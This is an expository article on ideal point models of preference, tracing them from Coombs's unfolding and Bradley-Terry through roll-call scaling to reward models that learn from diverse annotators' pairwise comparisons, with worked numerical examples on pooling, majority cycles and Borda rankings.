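# Ideal point models for learning the preferences of diverse groups, and how they generalise the Bradley-Terry model

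## Paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model and the idea of an ideal point

An ideal point model is a statistical model of preference that places people and the things they judge in one space. Each person's position is called their ideal point, and people tend to prefer whatever lies closer to their own. Psychologists devised the idea around 1950, marketing researchers used it to map consumers against brands, and political scientists use it to place legislators on a left-right line. More recently, machine-learning researchers have applied it to the judgements from which AI systems learn what people want. The standard model for those judgements, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each item a single score for everyone. It is the special case of the ideal point model in which everyone has the same ideal point.

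### Paired comparisons and scores

In a paired comparison, one person judges which of two items is better. *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model* (DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg, 1987) traces the method to Gustav Fechner, who introduced it in 1860, and Louis Thurstone, who extended it in the 1920s. Researchers use it when no instrument can measure the quality they care about, as in taste tests, colour comparisons or staff assessments.

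Ratings on a scale of one to seven depend on how each person uses the scale, so a strict rater's five may be a generous rater's seven. Asking only which of two items is better avoids this problem, although the answers look less informative than ratings. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for ten items to 1,225 for fifty, so researchers often show each person only some of them. People also contradict themselves, and the same consumer may prefer A to B, B to C, and then C to A. DeSarbo and colleagues give these cycles as the reason that paired comparisons need a probabilistic model, in which the better item wins often but not always.

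Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the best known of these models in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. Each item a has one score s(a), and

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(a) − s(b)])).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Take three items with scores 2, 1 and 0. The top item beats the middle one with probability 0.73, the middle one beats the bottom one with the same probability, and the top beats the bottom with probability 0.88. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences. In practice, people use the model to estimate scores from recorded comparisons. If 73 of 100 comparisons favour one item over another, the estimated difference in their scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. With many items, the maximum likelihood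 estimate is the set of scores that makes all the recorded judgements together most probable. The fitted scores can also be used to predict the results for pairs that nobody compared.

The logistic function is one choice among many. Carroll and De Soete (1991), in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, write the general form as

P(a preferred to b) = F(u(a) − u(b)),

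where u is the utility of an item, meaning how much the person values it, and F is any increasing function with F(0) = 1/2 and F(x) = 1 − F(−x). Those two conditions mean that equal utilities give an even chance and that the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to one. Statisticians call F the link function, since it turns a difference in utility into a probability of choice.

Thurstone's 1927 model is the other famous member of the family. In *The Measurement of Value*, a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution whose mean is the item's scale value and whose spread is wider for ambiguous items. A person comparing items a and b in effect draws one impression of each and picks the higher. If the two draws are independent, their difference is also normal, and the probability of choosing a is Φ((mean of a − mean of b) /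 standard deviation of the difference), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, every item has the same spread, so the divisor is constant and F is just the cumulative normal curve.

For most purposes, the choice between the two links hardly matters. After rescaling by 1.7, the normal link gives probabilities of 0.72 and 0.88 for score differences of 1 and 2, against 0.73 and 0.88 for the logistic. They differ more at the extremes. At a difference of 4, the chance that the lower-scored item wins is 0.9% under the normal link and 1.8% under the logistic. Carroll and De Soete write that Bradley and Terry chose the logistic form because it was statistically convenient and seemed to fit. Duncan Luce derived it from more basic principles of choice in 1959, which is why the model often appears in the older literature as the Bradley-Terry-Luce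 model.

### What a reward model takes from the comparisons

Developers of language models use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn human judgements into a training signal. They show annotators two responses to the same prompt and record which one each annotator prefers. They then train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of −log P, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice. The value of −log P is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so comparisons that the network ranks wrongly change it more. Because the network computes scores from the text, it can also score responses that no annotator has seen. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement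 learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the higher-scoring ones, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the annotator. A pooled fit, which fits a single model to everyone's comparisons, therefore treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common score. This practice predates language models. Carroll and De Soete point out that experimenters can rarely ask the same person the same question many times, because people remember their earlier answer and stick to it. Experimenters ask different people instead, and often treat them as repeated trials of a single subject.

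A shared score cannot distinguish a mild preference that everyone holds from strong preferences that conflict. Suppose that 73 of 100 annotators prefer a brief answer to a detailed one. Every annotator might lean mildly towards brevity and choose the brief answer about 73% of the time, or 73 of them might always want brevity and the other 27 always want detail. The pooled fit gives a score difference of about 1 in both cases. If the annotators split evenly, the difference is zero, and the language model receives no signal about length even though every annotator may care about it a great deal. A shared score is a good assumption when people want the same thing and differ only through slips and inattention. When they want different things, the scores must be able to vary from person to person while staying related, because nobody supplies enough comparisons for their scores to be fitted from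 scratch.

### Coombs and unfolding

Clyde Coombs, an American psychologist who had trained under Thurstone in Chicago, found a way to do this. He began work on the ideal point during a year at Harvard in 1948-49, according to *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir by his former student and co-author Tversky (1992). His paper "Psychological scaling without a unit of measurement" appeared in 1950, although Tversky traces the central ideas to another paper, from 1952. Coombs thought that Thurstone's probabilistic approach rested on strong and largely unverifiable assumptions, and he wanted to start from rankings alone.

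In the simplest version, people and items have positions on the same line. For example, four candidates, A to D, might stand at 0, 1, 3 and 6 on a left-right scale. Each voter ranks them by distance from his or her own position, nearest first. Coombs pictured this as folding the line at the voter's position, so that the left side lies on top of the right. Reading outwards from the fold gives the voter's ranking. The researcher has only the folded lines, one for each voter, and must unfold them to recover the common line. Coombs called the individual rankings I scales and the common line the J scale.

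| Voter's position | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | A B C D |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | B A C D |
| 1.5 to 2 | B C A D |
| 2 to 3 | C B A D |
| 3 to 3.5 | C B D A |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | C D B A |
| above 4.5 | D C B A |

The ranking changes only where a voter crosses the midpoint between two candidates. Four candidates have six midpoints, which cut the line into seven stretches, so only 7 of the 24 rankings can occur. No voter puts B or C last, for instance. This restriction gives the model its force, but can also make it fail. Voters can still disagree completely, with some ranking the candidates A B C D and others D C B A, but a population with many voters who prefer both extremes to the centre does not fit on a line.

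The rankings also carry some information about distances. A voter who ranks the candidates C B A D must be to the right of the midpoint between B and C and to the left of the midpoint between A and D. This is possible only if the gap between A and B is smaller than the gap between C and D. The ranking B C D A would imply the reverse, so the two rankings cannot both appear in error-free data. With enough such rankings, Coombs could order some of the gaps by size without anyone reporting a number. However, a given ranking is compatible with many different lines, and Hettmansperger and Thomas, in *Estimation of J Scales for Unidimensional Unfolding*, call the inference from the rankings back to the line a major problem for the theory.

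Ideal point models assume that people can like an intermediate level of something best. Everyone wants more money and less pain, but people usually prefer an intermediate level of temperature, risk or political conservatism, and the preferred level differs from person to person. Economists and psychologists call such preferences single-peaked. To explain the peak, Coombs proposed that as people get more of something, its good effects level off while its bad effects grow faster, so that beyond some point the harm from having more outweighs the benefit.

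He also tested the idea outside politics. With his wife Lolagene Coombs, who studied fertility, he measured preferences about family composition in many countries. Tversky reports that ideal points for the number of children and the balance between the sexes described people's preferences better than ideal points for the number of boys and the number of girls. Using boys plus girls and boys minus girls as the axes only turns the original axes by 45 degrees, so with ordinary Euclidean distance the two descriptions would fit equally well. The difference in fit suggests that people do not weigh every direction of the space alike, which matters when the distance has to be estimated from data.

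### Adding chance to the ideal point

Joseph Bennett and William Hays extended unfolding to several dimensions in 1960. In two dimensions, all the items that a person likes equally well lie on a circle around their ideal point. Coombs's rule was still deterministic, but real people are inconsistent. Probabilistic one-dimensional versions appeared from 1961. DeSarbo and colleagues could find only three predecessors to their 1987 model for paired comparisons in several dimensions.

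The earliest of the three, *An Individual Difference Model for the Multidimensional Analysis of Preference Data* (Schönemann and Wang, 1972), combines Bradley-Terry-Luce choice probabilities with Coombs's ideal points. Schönemann and Wang thought the combined model was more realistic for some choices than either Thurstone's model or Bradley-Terry-Luce, because it has several dimensions and lets individuals differ. They did not claim that it would suit every choice, and they saw it as an advantage that data could refute it. Researchers are now bringing the same combination to reward modelling, more than fifty years later.

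Joseph Zinnes and Richard Griggs followed in 1974 with a model closer to Thurstone's. The positions of both people and items vary according to normal distributions, and a person draws a new ideal point for each of the two items in a pair. Zinnes and Griggs checked their approximate formula in a simulation with only nine items and three people in two dimensions, because such problems had to be small at the time.

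*The wandering ideal point model* (De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo, 1986) addresses a different defect. Every model of the form F(u(a) − u(b)) satisfies strong stochastic transitivity: if a usually beats b, and b usually beats c, then a beats c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Carroll and De Soete illustrate the problem with a choice of holidays. Someone has no preference between Hawaii and Acapulco, but would always take Hawaii plus one dollar over Hawaii alone. Since Hawaii and Acapulco have equal utility, the model implies that this person would also always take Hawaii plus one dollar over Acapulco, which is absurd.

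In the wandering model a person's ideal point moves from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution around a centre, and the person picks whichever item is closer at that moment. With a spread of one unit in every direction, a short calculation gives

P(j preferred to k) = Φ( [d²(k) − d²(j)] / [2 d(j,k)] ),

where d(j) and d(k) are the distances of the two items from the centre and d(j,k) is their distance from each other. The divisor does the work. A small advantage decides the matter between two nearly identical items and counts for little between two very different ones. Put Hawaii at (−5, 0), Acapulco at (5, 0) and the centre of the person's ideal points at (0, 20), with money on the second axis, and let the dollar move Hawaii up by 0.01. Hawaii plus a dollar then beats plain Hawaii practically every time and beats Acapulco with probability 0.51. The model satisfies only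 a weaker condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, under which a must beat c at least as often as the smaller of the two rates.

The trouble was the data it needed. To estimate a separate centre for each person, the wandering model requires every person to judge the same pairs repeatedly; without that, one can estimate only a single centre for the whole sample, which defeats the purpose. DeSarbo and colleagues therefore kept each ideal point fixed and put the randomness into the judgement. A person's dislike of an item is its squared distance from the ideal point plus a normal error, which gives

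P(i prefers j to k) = Φ( [d²(i,k) − d²(i,j)] / (σ√2) ),

with σ the size of person i's error. The divisor no longer depends on the items, so the holiday problem returns within each person. In exchange, one round of comparisons per person is enough. They could also make a consumer's ideal point a function of background variables such as demographic ones, and a brand's position a function of its features, and they illustrated the method with over-the-counter painkillers. Both devices anticipate the recent work, in which a model has to place people and texts from what it knows about them.

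### Legislators and roll-call votes

Political scientists applied the ideal point to roll-call votes. Like an annotator's judgement, a roll-call vote is a paired comparison, in this case between the outcome if the bill passes and the outcome if it fails. In 1985 Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal published NOMINATE, a method with a logistic link that estimates the positions of legislators and outcomes together from recorded votes alone, and applied it to the US House and Senate. In 2004 Joshua Clinton, Simon Jackman and Douglas Rivers proposed a Bayesian alternative that uses squared distance and normal errors, much as the marketing model does, and also estimates the uncertainty in each legislator's position.

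With squared distances on a single line, the chance of a yes vote depends on which side of the midpoint between the two outcomes the legislator stands, and how far from it. This is the same kind of midpoint as in Coombs's model. The votes can locate the midpoint but not the two outcomes separately, because a wide gap between them with a lot of noise gives the same vote probabilities as a narrow gap with little noise. Legislatures also produce unusually large amounts of data, since hundreds of members vote on the same hundreds of bills. Annotators of a language model may each judge only a few dozen pairs of responses, many of which no one else sees.

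In 2024, Daiwei Chen, Yi Chen, Aniket Rege and Ramya Korlakai Vinayak applied the ideal point to reward modelling with PAL, a method that builds each person's preferences from a few shared ones. They published another version in 2025. PAL uses a neural network to compute the positions of prompts and responses, whereas the marketing researchers had estimated a position for each brand.

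## How the ideal point model contains Bradley-Terry and goes beyond it

PAL and the older marketing models get their positions in different ways, but they turn positions into choices by the same formula. Let x and y be the positions of two items in the latent space, the space in which both items and people have coordinates, and let a be a person's ideal point. The person's utility for an item is minus its squared distance from a, so

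P(x preferred to y) = F(|y − a|² − |x − a|²),

where |y − a| is the distance from y to a and F is the link function. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, allow any valid link, and note that the logistic one gives a Bradley-Terry model with distance-based scores. To see this, write s(x) for −|x − a|². The difference inside F is then s(x) − s(y), as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

With squared distance, the model assumes that people are surer of their choice between two items a fixed distance apart when both are further from their ideal point. A person at 0 prefers an item at 0 to an item at 1 with probability 0.73, an item at 1 to an item at 2 with probability 0.95, and an item at 5 to an item at 6 practically always. Cooper and Nakanishi (1983), in *Two logit models for external analysis of preferences*, liked that preference stays almost at its maximum in a region around the ideal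 point. The near-certainty far from the ideal point is harder to believe, since someone choosing between two very bad items may not care much which one they get.

The relation also runs the other way. Given any set of Bradley-Terry scores, put an ideal point a anywhere and place each item at distance

d(x) = √(max s − s(x))

from it, where max s is the highest score. Minus the squared distance is then s(x) − max s, and the constant max s cancels in every comparison. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give distances of 0, 1 and 1.41. The directions are free, so all the items can lie on one line, on either side of a. If everybody shares this point, everybody has the original scores, and the pooled choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley-Terry.

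Bradley-Terry is therefore the ideal point model in which everyone shares a single point. If items can be placed anywhere, their distances from that point are just another way to write a list of scores, so the ideal point model improves on Bradley-Terry only when people's points can differ.

The equivalence depends on being free to choose the items' positions. If a pretrained language model fixes those positions, a single ideal point with ordinary distance can produce only some sets of scores, and an ordinary reward model, which can learn any function of the text, may fit better. PAL avoids this limit by learning a further mapping from the pretrained positions to the space where it measures distance.

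### Expanding the square

Multiplying out the squared distance gives

−|x − a|² = 2a·x − |x|² − |a|².

The dot denotes the inner product, which multiplies the two points coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. The last term depends only on the person, so it cancels whenever that person compares two items. The remaining terms are 2a·x, a weighted sum of the item's attributes with weights specific to the person, and −|x|², an item term that is the same for everyone. The term 2a·x alone would be a vector model, in which more of an attribute is always better or always worse for a given person.

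People can have different peaks even though the penalty is the same for everyone. Suppose that the only attribute is how detailed a response is, on a scale from 0 to 6, and that one person's ideal is 3. For responses at 1, 3 and 5, the linear part is 6, 18 and 30, and the penalty is 1, 9 and 25. The totals are 5, 9 and 5, so the response with too much detail scores the same as the one with too little. For someone whose ideal is 5, the penalties are unchanged but the linear parts are 10, 30 and 50, so the totals are 9, 21 and 25. For a person with ideal a, each extra unit of detail adds 2a to the linear part, while the penalty grows at a rate of 2x, so the total peaks at x = a. This is close to Coombs's explanation of single-peaked preferences.

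The same split holds when some directions of the space count more than others. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) expands a Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance after a matrix M has stretched or tilted the space. Utility becomes 2aᵀMx − xᵀMx plus a constant for the person. The item term xᵀMx is still common to everyone, as long as everyone shares M. The paper also replaces the unknown point a with the vector −2Ma, called the pseudo-ideal point. This makes differences in squared distance linear in everything that has to be learned, because M and a are no longer multiplied together.

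For a single pair, the expansion simplifies further. With m for the midpoint between x and y, the log-odds of choosing x (the logarithm of the chance of choosing x divided by the chance of choosing y) are

2(x − y)·(a − m).

The log-odds are zero when the person's ideal point is equally far from both items. Such points form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in general. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) therefore treats each answer as a report of which side of the hyperplane the person's ideal point is on. In one dimension, the hyperplane is Coombs's midpoint between the two items.

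Because the log-odds are linear in a, the chance that a person prefers x to y can only rise or only fall as their ideal point a moves in a straight line, even though their utility can rise and then fall as an attribute increases. If two people prefer x to y, anyone whose ideal point lies between theirs must also prefer x. For example, if the only dimension is left to right, the far left and the far right cannot both prefer x to y while the centre prefers y.

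Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, argue that this is too restrictive for some political and marketing surveys, where people at both ends of a scale may give the same answer for opposite reasons. They give an answer two attraction points, one on each side of the alternative, so that people at either end can favour it. With two possible answers, sending one of the outer points to infinity recovers the ordinary model, in which the probability of an answer can only rise or only fall along the scale. In comparisons between two AI responses, each response normally has one position, and the standard model can represent such agreement between opposite ends only by adding dimensions.

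### Vectors and far-off ideal points

An ideal point model in d dimensions can be written as a vector model in d + 1 dimensions by giving every item an extra attribute equal to −|x|² and every person a weight of 1 on it. Massimino and Davenport write that a traditional low-rank model, which is a vector model with learned attributes, cannot reproduce preferences that peak at an intermediate level. That is true if both models have the same attributes, but a vector model with the extra attribute can reproduce them.

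An ideal point model can likewise reproduce an inner-product model if we give each item an extra coordinate, chosen so that all items are equally far from the origin. The item term |x|² is then the same for every item and cancels, leaving only the inner product. Massimino and Davenport note this for items on a sphere, and one of PAL's two variants uses it by giving every response a vector of length one. Each model can therefore reproduce the other with one extra dimension. The practical reason to prefer one is that it may describe people with fewer dimensions, and so need fewer comparisons from each person. Massimino and Davenport cite two earlier studies in which the ideal point model described behaviour more accurately than factorisation did.

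There is also a direct route from one model to the other within the same space. Cooper and Nakanishi let the weight of the squared term vary. For a single attribute, utility is bx + cx², with a peak at −b/(2c) if c is negative. With b = 1, the peak lies at 5 if c = −0.1, at 50 if c = −0.01 and at 500 if c = −0.001. For items between 0 and 6, the last of these curves is almost a straight line. As c goes to zero the ideal point goes to infinity and the plain vector model remains. (It is not enough to move the ideal point away and leave the rest alone, because the differences in squared distance would then grow without limit and every choice would become certain.)

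The vector model is the special case c = 0, so one can test whether the squared term is needed. Cooper and Nakanishi did this on two old datasets. They computed the log-odds for each pair from pooled choices, then regressed them on the differences in the attributes and in the squared attributes.

In one, 143 salaried men compared nine plans for extra pay, holiday and retirement contributions. The vector model accounted for 83% of the variance in the log-odds and the ideal point model for 88%, but the improvement was not significant. In the other, people tasted canned green beans with sixteen combinations of salt and sugar in the brine. The vector model accounted for 24% of the variance and the ideal point model for 40%, a highly significant improvement (F = 29.8, compared with 3.0 for the pay plans). This fits common sense, since few people want less pay, but most like salt only up to a point.

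Neither result involves disagreement between people, because Cooper and Nakanishi assumed a homogeneous group and fitted one ideal point to all of it. Both of their models are therefore Bradley-Terry models with scores computed from the attributes. An ordinary reward model could learn a peak in saltiness just as well. Cooper and Nakanishi's regression also lets c be positive or negative. If c is positive, the group has an "anti-ideal" point that everyone wants to avoid, and if the signs differ between attributes, preference rises in some directions from the point and falls in others.

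Van Deun, Groenen and Delbeke (2005), in *VIPSCAL*, found that treating individuals' distant ideal points as vectors is less safe than textbooks suggest. Their method represents each person by either a vector or an ideal point, whichever fits better. They applied it to 39 university staff members' rankings of ten psychology journals and expected the people with distant ideal points to be represented by vectors, but some were not. For one of these people, two pairs of journals were almost tied in the vector's direction, and distances from the ideal point put both pairs in the opposite order.

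Their algebra shows how this happens. If the person is at the origin, item A at (−100, 2) and item B at (−100.01, 0), a vector pointing to the right favours A by a hundredth of a unit. But B is closer to the person, with a squared distance of about 10,002 against 10,004 for A. Van Deun and colleagues illustrate the difference with two companies that hire on verbal and performance intelligence and want as much of both as possible. When two candidates have nearly equal totals, the company that uses a vector hires the one with the higher total, while the company with a distant ideal point hires the more balanced one.

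For any fixed set of items without exact ties, an ideal point that is far enough away gives the same order as a vector, though it may have to be very far away if two items are nearly tied. This matters less in a probabilistic model, because near-ties have probabilities close to one half anyway.

Van Deun and colleagues also fitted rankings of fifteen breakfast items by 21 MBA students and their wives. Ideal points reproduced 75% of each person's pairwise orderings on average, compared with 68% for vectors. Some of that gap is to be expected, because the ideal point model has an extra number to fit for each person: an ideal point's distance from the origin affects the ranking, while a vector's length does not. The advantage disappeared when the fit started from random positions, even in the best of 50 attempts, so these figures are only weak evidence that the 42 people had ideal points.

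### Three items and two groups

Nothing so far has required more than one ideal point. The next example has two, with three items A, B and C at −1, 0 and 1 on a line. The ideal point is −1 for 60% of people and 1 for the other 40%, and a logistic link gives everyone's choice probabilities. A person at −1 has utilities of 0, −1 and −4 for A, B and C, and a person at 1 has utilities of −4, −1 and 0.

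| Comparison | People at −1 | People at 1 | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.458 | −0.17 |
| B over C | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.679 | 0.75 |
| A over C | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.596 | 0.39 |

Each group on its own follows a Bradley-Terry model, in which log-odds are differences in scores. The log-odds between A and B plus those between B and C must therefore equal those between A and C. In the left-hand group, for example, 1 + 3 = 4. The pooled log-odds fail this check, since −0.17 + 0.75 is 0.58, not 0.39, so no single set of scores reproduces the pooled choices. Pooling averages the probabilities, and an average of logistic curves is not generally another logistic curve.

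*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if and only if each item can be given a positive number such that the odds for every compared pair are the ratio of the two numbers. The odds around any closed loop must therefore multiply to 1, but for the loop from A to B to C and back to A they multiply to 1.21. The condition applies only to pairs that someone has compared. If annotators see just two responses to each prompt, there are no loops, and a separate, freely chosen score for each response can fit the pooled choices whatever people want.

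B beats A 54% of the time and C 68% of the time, although B is nobody's favourite and 60% of people like A best. B beats A because the majority prefers A only mildly, picking B more than a quarter of the time, while the minority almost never picks A. If each pair appears equally often, a pooled fit gives B a score about 0.23 above A's and 0.68 above C's.

The result depends on how noisy the choices are. If every squared distance counted 1.6 times as much, the majority would choose A over B more reliably and A would narrowly win. B is a decent compromise, since it is everyone's second choice and has the highest average utility. But it is the wrong answer for each individual, and someone who looked only at the scores would mistake it for the general favourite.

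The pooled fit also predicts the pooled probabilities well, giving 0.443, 0.664 and 0.611 for the three rows of the table, each within about 0.015 of the true figure. It would take around 1,400 judgements of each pair for the discrepancy in the log-odds to reach two standard errors. But for the choice between A and C, the fit predicts 0.61 for everybody, when the true probability is 0.98 for one group and 0.02 for the other. Almost all of the loss is in predicting individuals, which can't be seen in the pooled table.

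The log-odds check is a poor detector of disagreement for the same reason. If the two groups are equally large, the pooled log-odds are −0.45, 0.45 and 0. The first two sum to the third, so the most evenly divided population passes the check. People who agree can also fail it. Suppose everyone ranks three items the same way, but half of them answer at random while the other half follow Bradley-Terry scores of 4, 2 and 0. The two smaller steps have log-odds of 0.80 each, which sum to 1.60, but the direct comparison has log-odds of only 1.05.

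Pukdee and colleagues describe another way for a dataset to pass. If its builder draws the preferred and rejected responses independently, say from a good generator and a bad one, Bradley-Terry holds by construction, whatever people think of the responses. Finding out whether people differ requires knowing who made each judgement.

### Transitive people, cyclic majorities

Even when ideal points differ between people, the model keeps some of Bradley-Terry's restrictions. Each person still has a single numerical utility for each item, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z must also prefer x to z, apart from noise. The holiday problem with Hawaii and Acapulco therefore remains for each person. But a majority can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x even when each person's preferences are consistent.

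Three people in two dimensions are enough. Put items D, E and F at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4).

| Person's ideal point | Squared distance to D | to E | to F | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 9 | 17 | D E F |
| (4, 3) | 25 | 9 | 17 | E F D |
| (0, 3) | 9 | 25 | 1 | F D E |

Two of the three prefer D to E, two prefer E to F, and two prefer F to D. The gaps in squared distance are all at least 8, so the logistic noise has almost no effect and each pooled probability is about two thirds. The odds around the loop therefore multiply to about 8. Bradley-Terry fits these probabilities best by giving all three items the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair.

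This pattern is the Condorcet paradox, known in voting theory for more than two centuries. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show the limit of reward models in general. The paper requires only that a response preferred by a majority has the higher score, and assumes no particular link function. If there are no ties, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They exist for the earlier items A, B and C because the order B, A, C agrees with every majority, even though no scores give the right probabilities. They do not exist for D, E and F, because the majority preferences among those items form a cycle.

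When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the draws gave such a cycle. They also prove that with at least three labelers, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. This result holds both when all rankings are equally likely and under the Luce model, in which each labeler builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights.

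The second result is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly chosen labeler ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of both weights, which is exactly Bradley-Terry. The cycles come from polling a fixed number of labelers about more and more responses, many of them nearly tied. The cycles don't require opposed groups, and a large enough panel would remove any given cycle unless its responses were exactly tied. Liu and colleagues cite cyclic majorities in real voting data, but their theorems cannot show how often people's judgements of AI responses produce them.

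In the ideal point model, the number of dimensions limits which majority cycles can occur. If everyone always picks the closer item, there are no cycles in one dimension, because the majority on every pair agrees with the median person, whose choices are consistent. With n items, n − 1 dimensions are enough for every possible ranking to occur, so the model then allows any pattern of majorities that people with consistent preferences could produce.

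When choices are noisy, majority preferences can form a cycle even on a line. Suppose 60% of people are at −3 and 40% are at 3, and they compare items at −2.5, −2.1 and −1.5. The middle item beats the left one with probability 0.61 and the right item beats the middle one with probability 0.51, but the left item beats the right one with probability 0.53. The larger group's preference between neighbouring items is too weak to outweigh the smaller group's, but its preference between the left and right items is strong enough because they are further apart.

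Other researchers have built cycles into the preference model itself. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives each response a vector with an even number of coordinates, taken in pairs. With one pair, where response i has coordinates (p, q) and response j has (r, t), the log-odds that i beats j are pt − qr. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If the second coordinate is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to p − r, which is Bradley-Terry. But if three responses have vectors of length one pointing in directions 120 degrees apart, each beats the next in a cycle, with log-odds of 0.87, a probability of 0.70. With enough coordinates, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise log-odds, and it still needs only one vector per response instead of a separate calculation for every pair. In tests on cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues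 report almost perfect accuracy, where a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) goes further by separating the transitive part of a preference from the cyclic part. The two examples above illustrate one such split. For A, B and C, least squares divides the pooled log-odds into differences between scores and a small cyclic part of 0.06 per pair. For D, E and F, the scores are all equal, so the cyclic part is the entire log-odds, 0.69 per pair.

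This kind of model and the ideal point model explain a cycle differently. The model of Zhang and colleagues has no term for the person, so it treats the cycle as a property of the responses. Fitted to D, E and F, it would correctly predict that two thirds of people prefer D to E, but it would also predict a two-thirds chance that the person at (4, 3) prefers D, when that person almost never does. The ideal point model would predict all three people's preferences correctly. But if a single person consistently preferred D to E, E to F and F to D, no ideal point could reproduce the cycle. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Amos Tversky from 1969 as evidence that individuals can be intransitive. Pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the two explanations. To do that, the same people must judge all three pairs often enough to tell a stable cycle from an occasional mistake.

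## Checking whether the data call for more than one ideal point

Fitting an ideal point for every person takes more data and computation than fitting one set of scores for everyone, so it is worth checking first whether the comparisons justify it. Even when people differ, a pooled fit may be good enough for some purposes, depending on what its scores mean in such a population.

### What a pooled fit ranks by

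Fitting a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood makes each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair appears equally often, a higher score means more expected wins, so the fitted scores rank the items by their average chance of beating the others. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. In the earlier example with groups at −1 and 1, B wins 61% of its comparisons, A wins 53% and C wins 36%, and the pooled scores rank them in that order.

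Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved this result for reward models fitted to people with different preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Pukdee and colleagues describe the fit as the Bradley-Terry model closest to the pooled choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

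The average chance of winning can rank items differently from average utility. Suppose item A is at 0 and item B is at 1, with 60% of people at −1 and 40% at 5. The first group prefers A by 3 units of utility and chooses it with probability 0.95. The second group prefers B by 9 units and almost never chooses A. Overall, A wins 57% of the time, so the pooled fit ranks it first. But B's average utility is higher by 1.8, because 40% of 9 is 3.6 and 60% of 3 is 1.8. The rankings differ because the logistic function is nearly flat at large differences, so preferring an item by 9 units instead of 3 only slightly raises the chance of choosing it.

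In the ideal point model, average utility ranks items as a single person at the mean ideal point would, because the penalty |x|² is the same for everyone and averaging over people changes only the linear part. The mean here is 1.4, and someone at 1.4 prefers B by exactly 1.8. A single ideal point could therefore represent the average, but the pooled fit puts that point at 0.36 instead.

It is debatable whether B is the better choice. Most people prefer A, and the model measures each person's utilities in units of their own noise, so a careful annotator looks the same as one who cares a great deal. Shirali and colleagues defend averaging with a proof. Comparisons determine each group's utilities only up to an added constant, and a rule for combining the groups' utilities should not depend on that constant. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, which rules out, for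 example, maximising the utility of the worst-off group. The proof assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone.

The Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives the annotators see. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group gives three responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average utility. DPO ranks it above the first when the third response makes up 2% of the sample, but reverses that order at 4%. More data would not help, since the result already assumes unlimited data.

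They found the same sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They used the answers to estimate utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda winner was "not too likely", the third of the four answers, although no group ranked it first. Average utility favoured "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each answer served as the alternative produced a different Borda winner.

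In general, no other way of fitting the same anonymous labels can recover the average utility. If the second group in the example with A and B stood at 2.5 instead of 5, A's share would rise only from 57.2% to 57.9%, but A would now have the higher average utility, by 0.2. A population in which everyone leans slightly towards A could also produce either share exactly.

### Recovering the average without individual models

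Two recent methods avoid this problem, one by assuming more about the population and the other by recording more about each choice. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around their mean. People then split evenly between two items with the same average utility, and raising one item's utility for everyone raises its share. The majority therefore chooses the item with the higher average utility in each pair. The sign estimator ignores the sizes of the majorities and chooses scores that agree with as many of the recorded comparisons as possible.

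The usual pooled fit can be wrong even when the symmetry holds. Aouad and colleagues show that, when differences between items are normally distributed, this fit gives more weight to people whose choices are more uncertain. On a single pair, someone equally likely to pick either item gets a weight of 0.25, while someone who picks one item 95% of the time gets about 0.05.

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated personas calibrated to real users, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and the true average preference fell from 63 degrees to 41, which is still a large error, and the share of comparisons on which the two disagreed fell from 12% to 8%. The guaranteed rate of convergence is also slow, since halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons, while most estimators need four times as many.

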